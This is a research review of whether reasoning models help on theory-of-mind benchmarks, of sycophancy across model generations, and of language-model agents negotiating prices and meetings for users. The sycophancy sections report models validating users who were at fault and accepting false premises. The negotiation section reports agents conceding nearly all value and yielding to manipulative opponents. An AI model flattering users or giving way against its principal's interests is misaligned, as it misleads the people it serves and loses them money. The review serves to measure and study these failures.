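| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 79.7 → 80.3 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 60.7 → 54.7 |
| GPT-4o → o3 | 79.7 → 81.8 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 60.7 → 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 76.3 → 80.1 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 69.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 67.4 → 72.9 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 55.8 → 48.1 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 75.4 → 77.5 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 58.6 → 68.0 |

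The reasoning models scored higher than their counterparts in every comparison on ToMBench and lower in every comparison on ToMATO, mostly by small margins. The differences on HiToM were larger, and favored reasoning models in some comparisons and their counterparts in others. Gong and colleagues conclude that progress in formal reasoning does not fully transfer to theory of mind.

De Haan and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, based partly on their own small tests and partly on scores Kim and colleagues published in 2025. On FANToM, which tests who knows what in a group conversation, o1-preview had a strict score of 44.4% and R1 had 37.9%. GPT-4o scored 11.1%, and Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen 2.5 all scored below 2%. On MMToM-QA, where the model reads about someone searching a house and infers what they believe and what they are looking for, o1 scored about 76% and GPT-4o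 56.5%. But R1 scored only 49% on MMToM-QA, and the smaller reasoning model o3-mini never got above 2% on FANToM's strict score.

### Where the disagreement comes from

The papers share no benchmark, and they score answers differently. Gong and colleagues count each question separately, whereas FANToM's strict score magnifies small differences in accuracy and consistency. This is probably one reason the lead of reasoning models looks largest on FANToM.

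Most of the models that trail on FANToM come from different companies than o1 and R1, and the comparison omits DeepSeek-V3, the natural counterpart of R1. It therefore mixes the effect of reasoning with other differences between the companies' models.

The most important difference is the baseline. Kim and colleagues also tested ordinary models prompted to reason step by step, but de Haan and colleagues left those results out of their table. With that prompt, GPT-4o's strict score on FANToM rose from 11.1% to 40.7%, which is slightly higher than R1's score and higher than o1's at every setting. Only o1-preview did better, but its 4-point lead means little with just 64 conversations.

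Gong and colleagues found much the same on HiToM. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3 from 66.5% to 72.3%, close to o3's score, and the larger Qwen3 from 52.5% to 64.7%. The starting scores are 3 and 6 points lower than in the table above, so differences of that size between models deserve some caution. The two papers' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. Some written reasoning clearly helps a model keep track of who believes what, but training a model to reason often adds little beyond simply asking it to.

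ToMATO is an exception, since reasoning did not help in any pair. Its questions may be less suited to deduction. In the example about Liam, all four options describe plausible feelings about Ethan's troubles, such as anxiety about raising the subject or relief that Ethan is finally accepting help. A model has to judge which one fits that moment in the conversation, and it can't check the answer by tracking who left the room.

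### Why long reasoning goes wrong

R1's wrong answers on HiToM were mostly very long, most often 8,000 to 10,000 characters. By itself, this is weak evidence that length causes errors, because harder questions produce both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Kim and colleagues also found that wrong answers were longer on one set of stories about moved objects, but not on MMToM-QA.

Gong and colleagues therefore varied the amount of reasoning directly. OpenAI's o3 has an adjustable reasoning-effort setting, and the model's HiToM score fell from 83.8% at the lowest setting to 69.3% at the highest. Even the lower score is above GPT-4o's 60.7%, so the result is evidence only against long reasoning, not against reasoning in general. The smaller Qwen3 model improved from 48.1% to 70.6% when the researchers stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, far above the 55.8% it scored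 without reasoning. On ToMATO and ToMBench, o3's effort setting made almost no difference.

Since the best limit varied between models and tests, the team also tried a more flexible rule. Reasoning models often write "wait" when they question or recheck something, so the team had a program stop the reasoning at the third "wait" and prompt the model to answer. On HiToM, this raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs from 57.1% to 70.1%, but the larger Qwen3 barely improved. On ToMATO, the two Qwen3 models rose to 70.0% and 72.4%, which only brought them back to about their scores without reasoning.

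A second explanation is that the models sometimes went through the answer options looking for a reason to pick each one, instead of working through the story. When the researchers removed the 15 options from HiToM and asked for the container directly, R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, while the smaller Qwen3 without reasoning dropped by about 5 points. Having models reason before they saw the options helped on HiToM but not on the other two benchmarks, where many answers are plausible. For example, when asked why a girl smiles at her friend, one model decided that she was agreeing to go to the park, which was not one of the options.

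The team also read wrong answers and found more familiar mistakes. Models updated a character's belief after the character had left, confused one character's perspective with another's, or took a character's claim about an object's location as fact. The team did not report how common each mistake was.

Part of the failure may have a simpler cause, which is the limit on output length. Gong and colleagues capped each model's output at 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the limit. In English that is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters, the same length at which R1's errors are concentrated. A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning gives no answer and gets no credit. This would explain why R1 did worst on the most deeply nested questions and why forcing an early answer helped so much.

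### Longer reasoning compared with larger models

An earlier study makes this suspicion more plausible. *Scaling LLMs' Social Reasoning* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-V3 and R1 on stories from the same benchmark, also with 15 options. Averaged over all levels of difficulty, V3 scored 70%, almost the same as in the later study, but R1 scored 90%, compared with 55% in the later study. On the most deeply nested questions, R1 scored 88% in the earlier study and 20% in the later one. Chance can't explain such a gap, even though the earlier study seems to have used only about 20 questions per level. The studies may have used different releases of R1 or different ways of reading its answers, but a limit that cut off only the long answers would fit the pattern well.

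Hou and colleagues compared larger models with longer reasoning, two ways of using more computing power. They sorted questions by story length and number of nested beliefs, and added two other benchmarks, in one of which characters talk to each other or watch in secret. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Comparison | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5: 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters | 60, 75, 81 | 40, 52, 54 |
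| Llama 3.1: 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters | 70, 75, 80 | 48, 55, 54 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 79 → 93 | 58 → 81 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 77 → 92 | 57 → 85 |

Size continued to help on the easier questions, but both families levelled off at about 54% on the harder ones, where reasoning models gained 23 and 28 points. The study doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because R1 and o1 were also trained differently from their counterparts, and it didn't test the ordinary models with step-by-step prompts. It is still good evidence that increasing model size alone is a poor way to solve long belief-tracking problems.

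R1's written steps suggest why reasoning helps. The model numbered the points in time, noted who was present at each, and built up the chain of beliefs one person at a time. But it also kept going back and forth between where the object really was and where a character thought it was, which only added unnecessary text on easier questions but could lead to the wrong answer on harder ones.

Hou and colleagues then trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 1,347 problems from mathematics, programming and a guessing game, each with a long worked solution. None of the problems tested social reasoning, yet the model's score on the harder social questions rose from 52% to 68%. A short reminder to consider the order of events and what each character believed raised it to 77%. This counts against Kim and colleagues' conclusion that training on mathematics or programming does not carry over to social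 reasoning. However, these questions resemble logic puzzles, so the gain may not extend to judging feelings or motives.

The kind of reasoning may matter more than its length. Kim and colleagues developed a method that first works out what a character saw at each step, then writes four guesses about the character's thoughts and weights them by how well they explain what the character does next. Combined with step-by-step reasoning, it raised GPT-4o's strict score on FANToM to 54.7%, well above o1's. On the same benchmark, removing the step about what the character saw lowered the method's score by 17 points, while removing the weighting made no difference.

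### What a speaker means

*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the best-controlled study of reasoning length, tested whether models infer what a speaker implies, changing only how much the models reasoned. For example, somebody who says "Some boys play" usually means that not all of them do, even though the sentence would still be true if they all did. A listener infers this by considering what the speaker would have said if all of them played.

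Reasoning made 30 of 40 open models less likely to choose the everyday reading of "some" or "or". GPT-5 chose the everyday readings about 20 percentage points less often at high effort than at minimal effort, but DeepSeek-V4 chose them more often with more reasoning.

In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, a little reasoning made the everyday reading of "some" more common, but longer reasoning made it less common. Compared with no reasoning, the everyday reading was 37 points more common after 128 tokens, 22 points less common after 1,024, and 28 points less common with no limit on reasoning length. In its reasoning, the model typically raised the everyday meaning early on and then rejected it because the sentence didn't strictly imply it. The literal reading is logically sound, but it is often a worse guess about what the speaker meant.

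Reasoning helped the same model with other remarks, improving its results by 11 points on figurative language and by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers. For example, someone who replies "I wore gloves" to "Did you leave fingerprints?" means no. Kou and colleagues therefore show that reasoning can push a model consistently towards a less human interpretation, but not that it makes models worse at understanding people in general.

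### Advice from somebody with an incentive

Listeners also need to consider why somebody is telling them something. Wu and colleagues showed models recommendations for a credit card, a medicine or a house. In the credit card scenario, the speaker was a romantic partner, a close friend, a neighbour or a stranger, and would earn between nothing and $1,000 if the listener signed up. The model rated the offer from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, it rated how much the speaker cared about the listener and would value the bonus.

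The researchers compared the first rating with a rational standard. It assumes that a speaker chooses what to recommend by weighing two gains:

speaker's goal = λ × listener's gain + (1 − λ) × speaker's own gain,

where λ is 1 for a purely altruistic speaker and 0 for a purely selfish one. A listener can use this to work out how far to trust a recommendation. Because the calculation uses each model's own ratings of the speaker and the bonus, it tests whether the model acts on its own judgements. The table shows the correlation with this standard, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

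| Model | The model is the customer | The model advises a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| o1 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.79 | −0.14 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Larger models generally did better than small ones, but the reasoning models did worse than the leading non-reasoning models of the time. R1 did reasonably well as the customer but failed completely as an adviser. Asking the non-reasoning models to reason step by step made no significant difference, so writing out reasons does not seem harmful by itself.

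The result for reasoning models is less certain than it looks in the table. Wu and colleagues limited these models' output to 750 tokens, which may have cut off some of the reasoning. They also ran them only 10 times per condition, compared with at least 40 for the other models. Fewer runs make the averages noisier, which tends to lower a correlation. R1 had the same token limit in both roles, though, so the limit explains its collapse as an adviser only if its reasoning was much longer in that role.

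In a separate experiment, reasoning made models easier to influence. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in an image, then saw another player's advice or secretly observed that player's answer. Like people, they gave more weight to the secretly observed answer. But when they reasoned first, they moved more than 60% of the way towards the other player's number in three of four cases, while people moved about 35% of the way.

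Real advertisements were much harder. On 300 sponsored messages from YouTube, the correlations for three ordinary models were all below 0.2. Reminding the models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to at most 0.31. Reasoning step by step did not generally help. The team did not test reasoning models on these messages.

### Competence or consistency?

Comparing Claude with and without reasoning supports de Haan and colleagues' view that reasoning mainly makes models more reliable. On ten of the 14 altered false-belief items, Claude scored 10 out of 10 with reasoning and 7 without it. Each deduction was half a point, for an answer that was nearly right or that Claude corrected when asked to explain. For example, it first said that Jake would believe a false label he had written himself, but corrected this when asked why. On the other four items, it scored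 zero both with and without reasoning. Reasoning thus fixed the half-point errors but none of the complete failures, although 14 items are too few to settle the question.

The larger Qwen3's results on HiToM fit this account less well. Of the 240 most deeply nested questions, it solved 97 without reasoning and 107 with it, but only 58 both with and without it. If reasoning simply made existing abilities more reliable, the model should have kept most of the 97. Lucky guesses and answers cut off by the output limit may explain some of the 39 it lost.

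De Haan and colleagues suggest a better test, in which the base model gets several attempts at each question and is scored correct if any one is right. If the base model then matches the reasoning model, it already had the ability. The questions would need open answers, because random guessing among HiToM's 15 options would be right at least once in ten attempts about half the time.

When a model tracks beliefs through a long story, reasoning seems to help it apply knowledge it largely has more consistently. I think that gain matters, because a model that can't reliably follow the steps can't be relied on for the answer. There is much less evidence that reasoning improves a model's judgement of feelings or motives. Training on the social task itself may make reasoning more useful. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026), models trained on theory-of-mind questions improved more when they reasoned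 before answering than when they answered directly.

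## Sycophancy across model generations

When a user asking for advice is wrong, language models often avoid saying so. Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user beyond what the facts support. It comes in two kinds, which researchers measure differently.

One kind of sycophancy is agreement with false statements. If a user writes "I think Nice is the capital of France", a sycophantic model agrees. A tester can count such errors because there is a correct answer. The other kind is social sycophancy, which protects the user's self-image. In an example from Cheng, Yu and colleagues' *ELEPHANT* (2026), a user asked whether it was wrong to pretend to be broke and unemployed in front of a girlfriend of two years. GPT-4o answered that the user was not at fault, because the behaviour seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".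 A tester can't look up whether that is true, and the girlfriend isn't in the conversation to dispute it.

A model's score for one kind of sycophancy is a poor predictor of its score for the other. Klem and Peters (2026) point out in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model in a test that mainly measures agreement on facts, and the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT. Any claim that sycophancy has risen or fallen therefore has to specify which kind.

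### Larger models and the user's opinions

Sycophancy was an early example of inverse scaling. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) tested models on questions from invented users who first introduced themselves in a way that revealed their views, for example on politics. Larger models more often gave the answer that matched the user's views, in some cases more than 90% of the time. Models not yet trained on human preferences did this about as often as models that had been, so that training can't have been the only cause.

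A model has to use social reasoning to infer a user's views from their introduction before it can match them. Larger models may have become more sycophantic partly because they were better at inferring those views.

Later evidence on size is mixed. Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier finding that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave in to users on factual questions twice as often as a 70-billion-parameter one. But the two sizes scored about the same on social sycophancy.

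### How ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy

ELEPHANT builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people want to maintain in front of others. A reply can protect a user's face by affirming them or by avoiding a challenge. Cheng and colleagues measured four ways of doing this:

- **Validation.** The reply affirms the user's feelings or point of view.
- **Indirectness.** The reply hedges or makes vague suggestions instead of giving clear advice.
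- **Framing.** The reply accepts a questionable assumption behind the user's message.
- **Moral sycophancy.** The reply takes the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is.

For the first three behaviours, the team used 3,027 requests for advice and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in every one of these posts. GPT-4o judged whether each reply showed the behaviour, and a model's score is its rate minus the rate in human replies to the same messages. The team also used 3,777 statements containing unsupported assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". These statements had no human replies, so the team used a baseline of 50%.

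The team tested 11 models between March and September 2025. On the requests for advice, the average model differed greatly from people:

| Percentage of replies that... | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| validate the user | 72 | 22 |
| avoid clear guidance | 84 | 21 |
| accept the user's framing | 88 | 60 |

Some of these differences between models and people are not errors. In ELEPHANT's example, a new mother asks how to make friends, and the human reply only recommends a mothers' group, but she may welcome some sympathy too. The posts where readers had blamed the poster are a better test, because validation is harder to justify there. On those posts, the models still showed these behaviours 46 percentage points more often than people did.

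To test moral sycophancy, the team took 1,591 posts in which readers had judged the writer not at fault and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. Each tested model read the two versions separately and answered only whether the writer was at fault. On average, the models found neither writer at fault in 48% of the pairs, ranging from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for the smallest Llama model.

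An advantage of this design is that a model doesn't have to share Reddit's moral standards to score well, since a consistent judge should clear only one side. But the score also depends on how lenient a model is in general. A model that cleared 70% of posts at random would clear both sides in 49% of pairs, and a model that blamed everyone would get a perfect score of zero. The team also assumed, without testing, that people would side with only one of the two writers. But people can also be misled when they hear only the wrongdoer's account, as in the studies of advice based on one side of a story.

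Cheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern with size. The Llama models with 8, 17 and 70 billion parameters cleared both sides in 68%, 56% and 67% of pairs. The Mistral models with 7 and 24 billion parameters did so in 49% and 67%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that social sycophancy does not depend on size. Five models are too few to support that conclusion, especially as the three Llama models come from different releases, but the results show no sign that larger models solve the problem.

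### Three generations of Gemini

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested eight versions of Google's Gemini on the same 350 prompts. Some contain false premises or faulty logic, and others ask for praise or for approval of something the user did. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored each reply from 1 (refusing or staying neutral) to 5 (enthusiastically endorsing a false or harmful premise).

Each model answered under three conditions. In one it had no extra instructions, in another it had a short instruction to correct false premises, and in the third it had to work through a longer checking procedure. The headline averages combine all three:

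| Gemini generation | Average over all conditions | No extra instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.43 | 1.90 |
| 2.5 | 1.83 | 2.64 |
| 3.0 | 1.48 | 2.01 |

Sycophancy rose in the middle generation, then fell almost back to its starting level. Keough calls the rise from generation 2.0 to generation 2.5 small in aggregate, based on a Cliff's delta of 0.19. This means that if we draw one reply at random from each generation, the 2.5 reply is 19 percentage points more likely to have the higher score than the 2.0 reply is. Ties are common because 68% of all replies scored exactly 1.

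The average rise across all three conditions was 0.40 points, but two of those conditions told the models to resist. Without those instructions, the rise was 0.74 points. It was also much larger for flattery than for false assumptions. When users demanded praise for their intellect or abilities, the share of replies that refused or corrected them fell from 72% to 43% and then recovered to 63%. For false assumptions about the world, the share stayed between 97% and 99% in all three generations, though that figure includes the replies with extra instructions.

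The generations also contain different mixes of models, as Gemini 2.0 had no large "Pro" version. Among the standard Flash models without extra instructions, sycophancy rose slightly, from 1.86 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.08 for Gemini 3.0. Over roughly the same period, the best Gemini score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 62% to 92%. Model size had no consistent effect on sycophancy. The Pro model was more sycophantic than Flash in generation 2.5 (1.94 against 1.71) but slightly less so in generation 3.0 (1.46 against 1.53).

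The exact scores deserve little weight. The Gemini judge was one of the tested models, and its severity scores correlated at only 0.23 with those of five human raters, who included Keough and three relatives. The rise and recovery are more reliable, because an outside model, DeepSeek V3, scored all three generations about half a point more leniently than the Gemini judge did.

### No trend across 102 models

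One company's models may not be typical. The broadest comparison is in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). Besides the two OpenAI models in their main experiment, they queried 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1.

Each model received 60 opening messages, two for each of 30 decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger. The user leaned one way in one message and the opposite way in the other. A Claude model counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each reply, and the score is the share of arguments that support that leaning. A model that gave the same reply to both messages would average 50%, so an average above 50% means that the model adapted its arguments to the user.

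All the models scored above 50%. The first few were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 the average has fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year, which is not statistically different from zero (p = 0.766). Ratings of agreement and flattery showed no significant trend either. Conlon and Schwardmann retested three models at their lowest and highest reasoning effort settings and found no consistent difference.

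This does not rule out a decline. The slope and its p-value imply a 95% range of roughly −1.8 to +1.3 points a year, so the average could have fallen by up to about five points since 2024. A faster fall is unlikely on this measure. But the method may understate changes, because Conlon and Schwardmann scored a reply as 50% when it had no arguments for either side, which happened 27% of the time. They also had to switch to a newer judge for models added after April 2026. And an average over 17 companies can hide a large improvement at one of them.

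The measure is also narrower than ELEPHANT's because it counts arguments about mostly economic choices, which don't require telling users that they behaved badly. One-sided arguments may do little harm in such choices. In an experiment with about 1,500 people, talking to a sycophantic chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, apparently because the chatbot still gave them useful information.

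### Large falls, and some reversals

OpenAI did make large improvements between two generations. It said when it released GPT-5 that it had tried to minimise sycophancy, and ELEPHANT includes both that model and the older GPT-4o:

| ELEPHANT measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clears both sides of a conflict | 40% | 22% |
| Validates posters at fault (points above people) | 76 | 45 |
| Is indirect with posters at fault (points above people) | 87 | 25 |
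| Accepts the framing of posters at fault (points above people) | 34 | 41 |
| Accepts unsupported assumptions (points above 50%) | 34 | 45 |

GPT-5 was much more direct than GPT-4o and less likely to side with everyone, but it accepted users' framing more often in two of the three sets of messages. It did so less often in the third set, the general requests for advice.

Klem and Peters describe another large drop, which Kirgis and colleagues measured in 20-turn conversations. Through the API, the interface programmers use, the average intensity of overt praise fell from 1.98 for GPT-4o to 0.77 for GPT-5, on a scale up to 3. On the ChatGPT website, it fell from 1.66 to 0.78.

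In spring 2026, Klem and Peters repeated parts of ELEPHANT with newer models, using 1,000 of the paired conflicts. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which a model cleared both sides, both in their results and in those of Cheng and colleagues.

| Developer | Earlier model | 2026 model through the API | 2026 model in the chat app |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 40; GPT-5: 22 | ChatGPT-5.3: 20 | 45 |
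| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash: 15 | Gemini 3 Flash: 11 | 21 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 15 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 22 | 38 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3: 65 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 82 | 43 |

Through the API, two developers' newer models were less sycophantic than their older ones, and two developers' newer models were more so. The interface mattered as much as the generation. ChatGPT-5.3 told both sides of a conflict that they were not at fault more than twice as often in the chat app as through the API, possibly because companies give their apps extra instructions to be warm and supportive. Since most sycophancy studies use the API, any drop in sycophancy they report may be smaller or absent for ordinary users.

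Part of OpenAI's improvement also seems to have disappeared in ChatGPT-5.3. GPT-4o validated posters at fault 76 percentage points more often than people did, so people validated them at most 24% of the time. GPT-5 was 45 points above people, so its rate was at most 69%. ChatGPT-5.3's rate was 96% through the API. By the same calculation, GPT-5 was indirect at most 38% of the time, compared with 75% for ChatGPT-5.3. The two models may serve different purposes, and Klem and Peters used only half of the posts, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to the sample.

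Results that rely on GPT-4o as a judge are less certain than the both-sides scores, which need no judge. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with human annotators at least 83% of the time. Klem and Peters found lower agreement when they had two people check 100 replies. On the replies where the two people agreed with each other about framing, GPT-4o matched them only 64% of the time. It found the problem in 52% of those replies, while the two people found it in 30%.

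### Does preference data reward sycophancy?

If the people who compare answers for preference training tend to choose the more flattering one, training will make flattery more likely. Cheng and colleagues tested whether people do prefer such answers, using 1,445 requests for advice from three public collections of these comparisons. The preferred answer validated the user 38% of the time and the rejected answer 33%. The preferred answer was also indirect more often (58% against 54%). In 10,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic collection, the preferred answers were again more often validating (5% against 4%) and indirect (47% against 41%). Preferred and rejected answers did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing in either sample.

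These differences are statistically reliable but small, and some of the agreement may be justified. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a model to judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which uses annotators from five countries.

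People often preferred agreement most when the user was right, which weakens the idea that they simply reward flattery. But when Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable answer still had a 23.4-point advantage. In Community Alignment, it had a 2.3-point disadvantage on such claims, so the choice of annotators and instructions may matter a great deal.

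Training can also amplify a small bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with an AI judge that rewarded values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Another model wrote the judge's instructions, which for social harmony included rewarding answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, models rewarded for these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models rewarded for the opposite. The gap was 0.3 points after ten steps. The experiment doesn't show how often training has this effect, because the team chose 20 values that seemed likely to produce it, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

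The direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without the flattering preferences, and neither team did this. Users do not always want more flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic slightly less useful than the ordinary one, which was already sycophantic.

### A wrong inference or a trained preference?

A model may flatter users because it misjudges what they want, which would be a failure of social reasoning. Or it may judge them correctly but have learned to please them, in which case better social reasoning would not help and might make the problem worse.

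The best evidence that models wrongly infer what users want comes from Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*. They asked models to describe what a user probably wanted. On personal questions, the most common two-word phrase in the answers was "seeking validation". For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it appeared in more than a quarter of the answers about posters who were at fault.

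The team tested whether such assumptions affect replies by training simple classifiers to find them in the internal activity of two Llama models, then adding or subtracting the corresponding directions while the models wrote. Strengthening assumptions such as "the user is seeking emotional support" made the replies more validating, and weakening them had the opposite effect. The effect on framing was small, and the effect on agreement with false statements was weak and inconsistent, which is another reason to treat the two kinds of sycophancy separately.

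The assumptions may be reasonable for conversations between people but wrong for conversations with a machine. Participants who read messages that implicitly sought reassurance said the writer mainly wanted comfort or reassurance 94% of the time. Those who imagined sending the same messages to an AI system expected that kind of support only 58% of the time. For posts from the Reddit forum, the figures were 68% and 54%. Models learn mostly from text that people wrote for each other, so they may carry over the wrong expectations. However, the two groups answered differently worded questions, and participants still expected emotional support from an AI system more than half the time. The models' assumptions therefore seem exaggerated rather than baseless. Larger models' assumptions also matched human annotators' judgements better, but the improvement levelled off well short of a perfect match.

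Other results suggest that models judge users accurately and then defer to them. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found inappropriate agreement in 34% of replies to users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of replies to users who welcomed it. Adding an accurate profile of the user raised the average rate by 7 percentage points, while somebody else's profile made no significant difference. Without a profile, the rate ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models, so a high rate is not inevitable in language models.

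Models can also stop flattering when told to. Keough's short instruction lowered the average sycophancy score from 2.21 to 1.16, close to the minimum of 1. This is good evidence that the models could disagree. But the test used only prompts meant to elicit sycophancy, so a model that disagreed with everyone would also have done well. A Claude model had written most of these prompts from Keough's examples. Targeted training can also reduce some forms of sycophancy.

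Knowing when to disagree is harder. ELEPHANT instructed GPT-4o to be less sycophantic "when it is appropriate to do so". On ordinary requests for advice, the model accepted the user's framing only about 2% of the time, compared with 60% for people, and it validated users even more than before. The instruction changed how often GPT-4o challenged users but did not help it judge which users needed challenging. That judgement requires social reasoning, even if the general tendency to please comes from training.

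The two explanations separate further when the posts are rewritten in the third person, so that the user no longer seems to be describing their own behaviour. GPT-4o's validation of posters at fault fell from 76 to 32 points above the human rate, so much of it had been a response to the user. But the rate at which it cleared both sides of a conflict fell only from 40% to 35%, and for the largest Llama model that rate rose from 67% to 68%. Flattery does not explain this second result well. The models seem to side with whoever the story is about, much as GPT-3 did when it gave answers that suited a scene's main character.

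## Negotiating for a user: deals closed on poor terms

A sycophantic model favours the person it is talking to. When a model negotiates for a user, it is mostly talking to the other side, so if it gives way too readily, the user loses money or a convenient appointment. Lawyers and economists call this arrangement a principal-agent relationship, in which an agent, such as an attorney or an estate agent, deals with other people on behalf of a principal. To negotiate well, a model has to work out what the other side wants and would accept, decide what to reveal, and know when to hold out.

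Bargaining over a price makes success easy to measure. The buyer's reservation price is the most they would pay, and the seller's is the least they would accept. Each side knows only its own. Any price between the two leaves both sides better off than no deal, and negotiation researchers call this range the zone of possible agreement.

Outcome optimality is the share of the available value that an agent wins for its user. For a buyer,

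outcome optimality = (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit).

Suppose a user would pay up to $100 for a used bicycle and the seller would accept as little as $60, which leaves $40 to divide. If the agent buys the bicycle for $96, the user gains $4 and the seller gains $36, so the score is 4/40, or 0.1. A price of $80 would score 0.5. A test that only recorded whether the agent bought the bicycle would score both deals the same.

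### Four models against the same opponent

Microsoft used this measure in *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026, to test GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. In the marketplace tasks, the model buys one product from a seller. In the calendar tasks, it arranges a meeting for the user. Each time slot has a value to the user between 0 and 1, and the other person's preferences are the exact reverse. At least three slots are free on both calendars, so there is always something to bargain over.

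The other side always opens by asking for a time when the user is busy or a price above the user's limit, and the two sides then have up to ten rounds to agree. Gemini 3 Flash played the other side in every task, so differences between scores reflect the tested models and not their opponents. Each model worked with a basic prompt, which described only its role and tools, and a "defensive" prompt, which also told it to consult every available source and push for the best possible outcome for the user.

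The models almost always booked the meeting or closed the deal. But in the marketplace, all four scored close to zero, which means they usually paid almost as much as the user was willing to pay. The defensive prompt raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12 in the marketplace and 0.21 in the calendar tasks, but it hardly helped GPT-4.1. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) suggests that targeted training may help more.

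A good price can be a matter of luck, if the seller happens to offer one. Microsoft therefore also scored how the models negotiated, by comparing each of their actions with what a simple fixed policy would have done at the same point. That policy gathers information first, opens with a position that favours the user, and gives way only when better options have run out. A model's due diligence is the share of its actions that match. Splitting both scores at 0.5 gives four classes:

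| | Due diligence below 0.5 | Due diligence of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of 0.5 or more | lucky | robust |
| Outcome below 0.5 | negligent | ineffective |

GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of the marketplace tasks. The three newer models were ineffective in about 90% of them, so they negotiated much more carefully but still got poor prices. This comparison can't separate the effect of model generation from that of reasoning, because the newer models ran at high reasoning settings while GPT-4.1 only had step-by-step prompting. The due diligence threshold of 0.5 is also low, since a model can reach it by preparing well and then giving in early. GPT-4.1 did something similar in one calendar task, where it first proposed the user's favourite slot but soon accepted a poor one.

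The calendar results were better, though it is unclear by how much. Microsoft reports an average score below 0.5, but also that the models were robust in more than half of the tasks, with 63% for GPT-4.1 and 90% for Gemini 3 Flash. These results are hard to reconcile for Gemini. If it scored at least 0.5 on 90% of tasks, its average must be at least 0.45, so the average could be below 0.5 only if the model nearly always settled about halfway. That is possible, since a task with three free slots may have a middle one worth about 0.5. The average may also combine several models, or the two results may come from different prompts. An even split would be far better than the marketplace results, but calling it "robust" would be an overstatement.

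Some opponents tried to manipulate the models by pressuring them or probing for private details. In the calendar tasks, the three models other than Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely refused to deal with these opponents and ended up with much worse meeting times. They refused more often in the marketplace. When they did negotiate there, manipulation made little difference because they had gained almost nothing from honest sellers either.

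### Why the buyers won so little

Gemini 3 Flash also played against itself. As a buyer with a high reasoning setting, it won almost nothing from a copy selling with a medium setting. If the two positions were equally strong, two copies of the same model should split the gains about evenly on average. The seller had much the same bargaining skills, so poor skill can't be the whole explanation, and something about the buyer's position must matter as well.

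The opening price is a likely cause, since it is always above the buyer's limit. A buyer that accepts any price within the limit will stop bargaining once the seller comes down to it, and pay close to the maximum. Letting the buyer make the first offer in half of the tasks would test this explanation.

In *AREG*, Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim had leading models try to talk each other out of money over several turns. The models were generally better at defending money than at extracting it, and skill at one correlated at only 0.33 with skill at the other. Asking the other side to verify its claims was a better defence than a flat refusal. A model's results as a seller may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it would buy.

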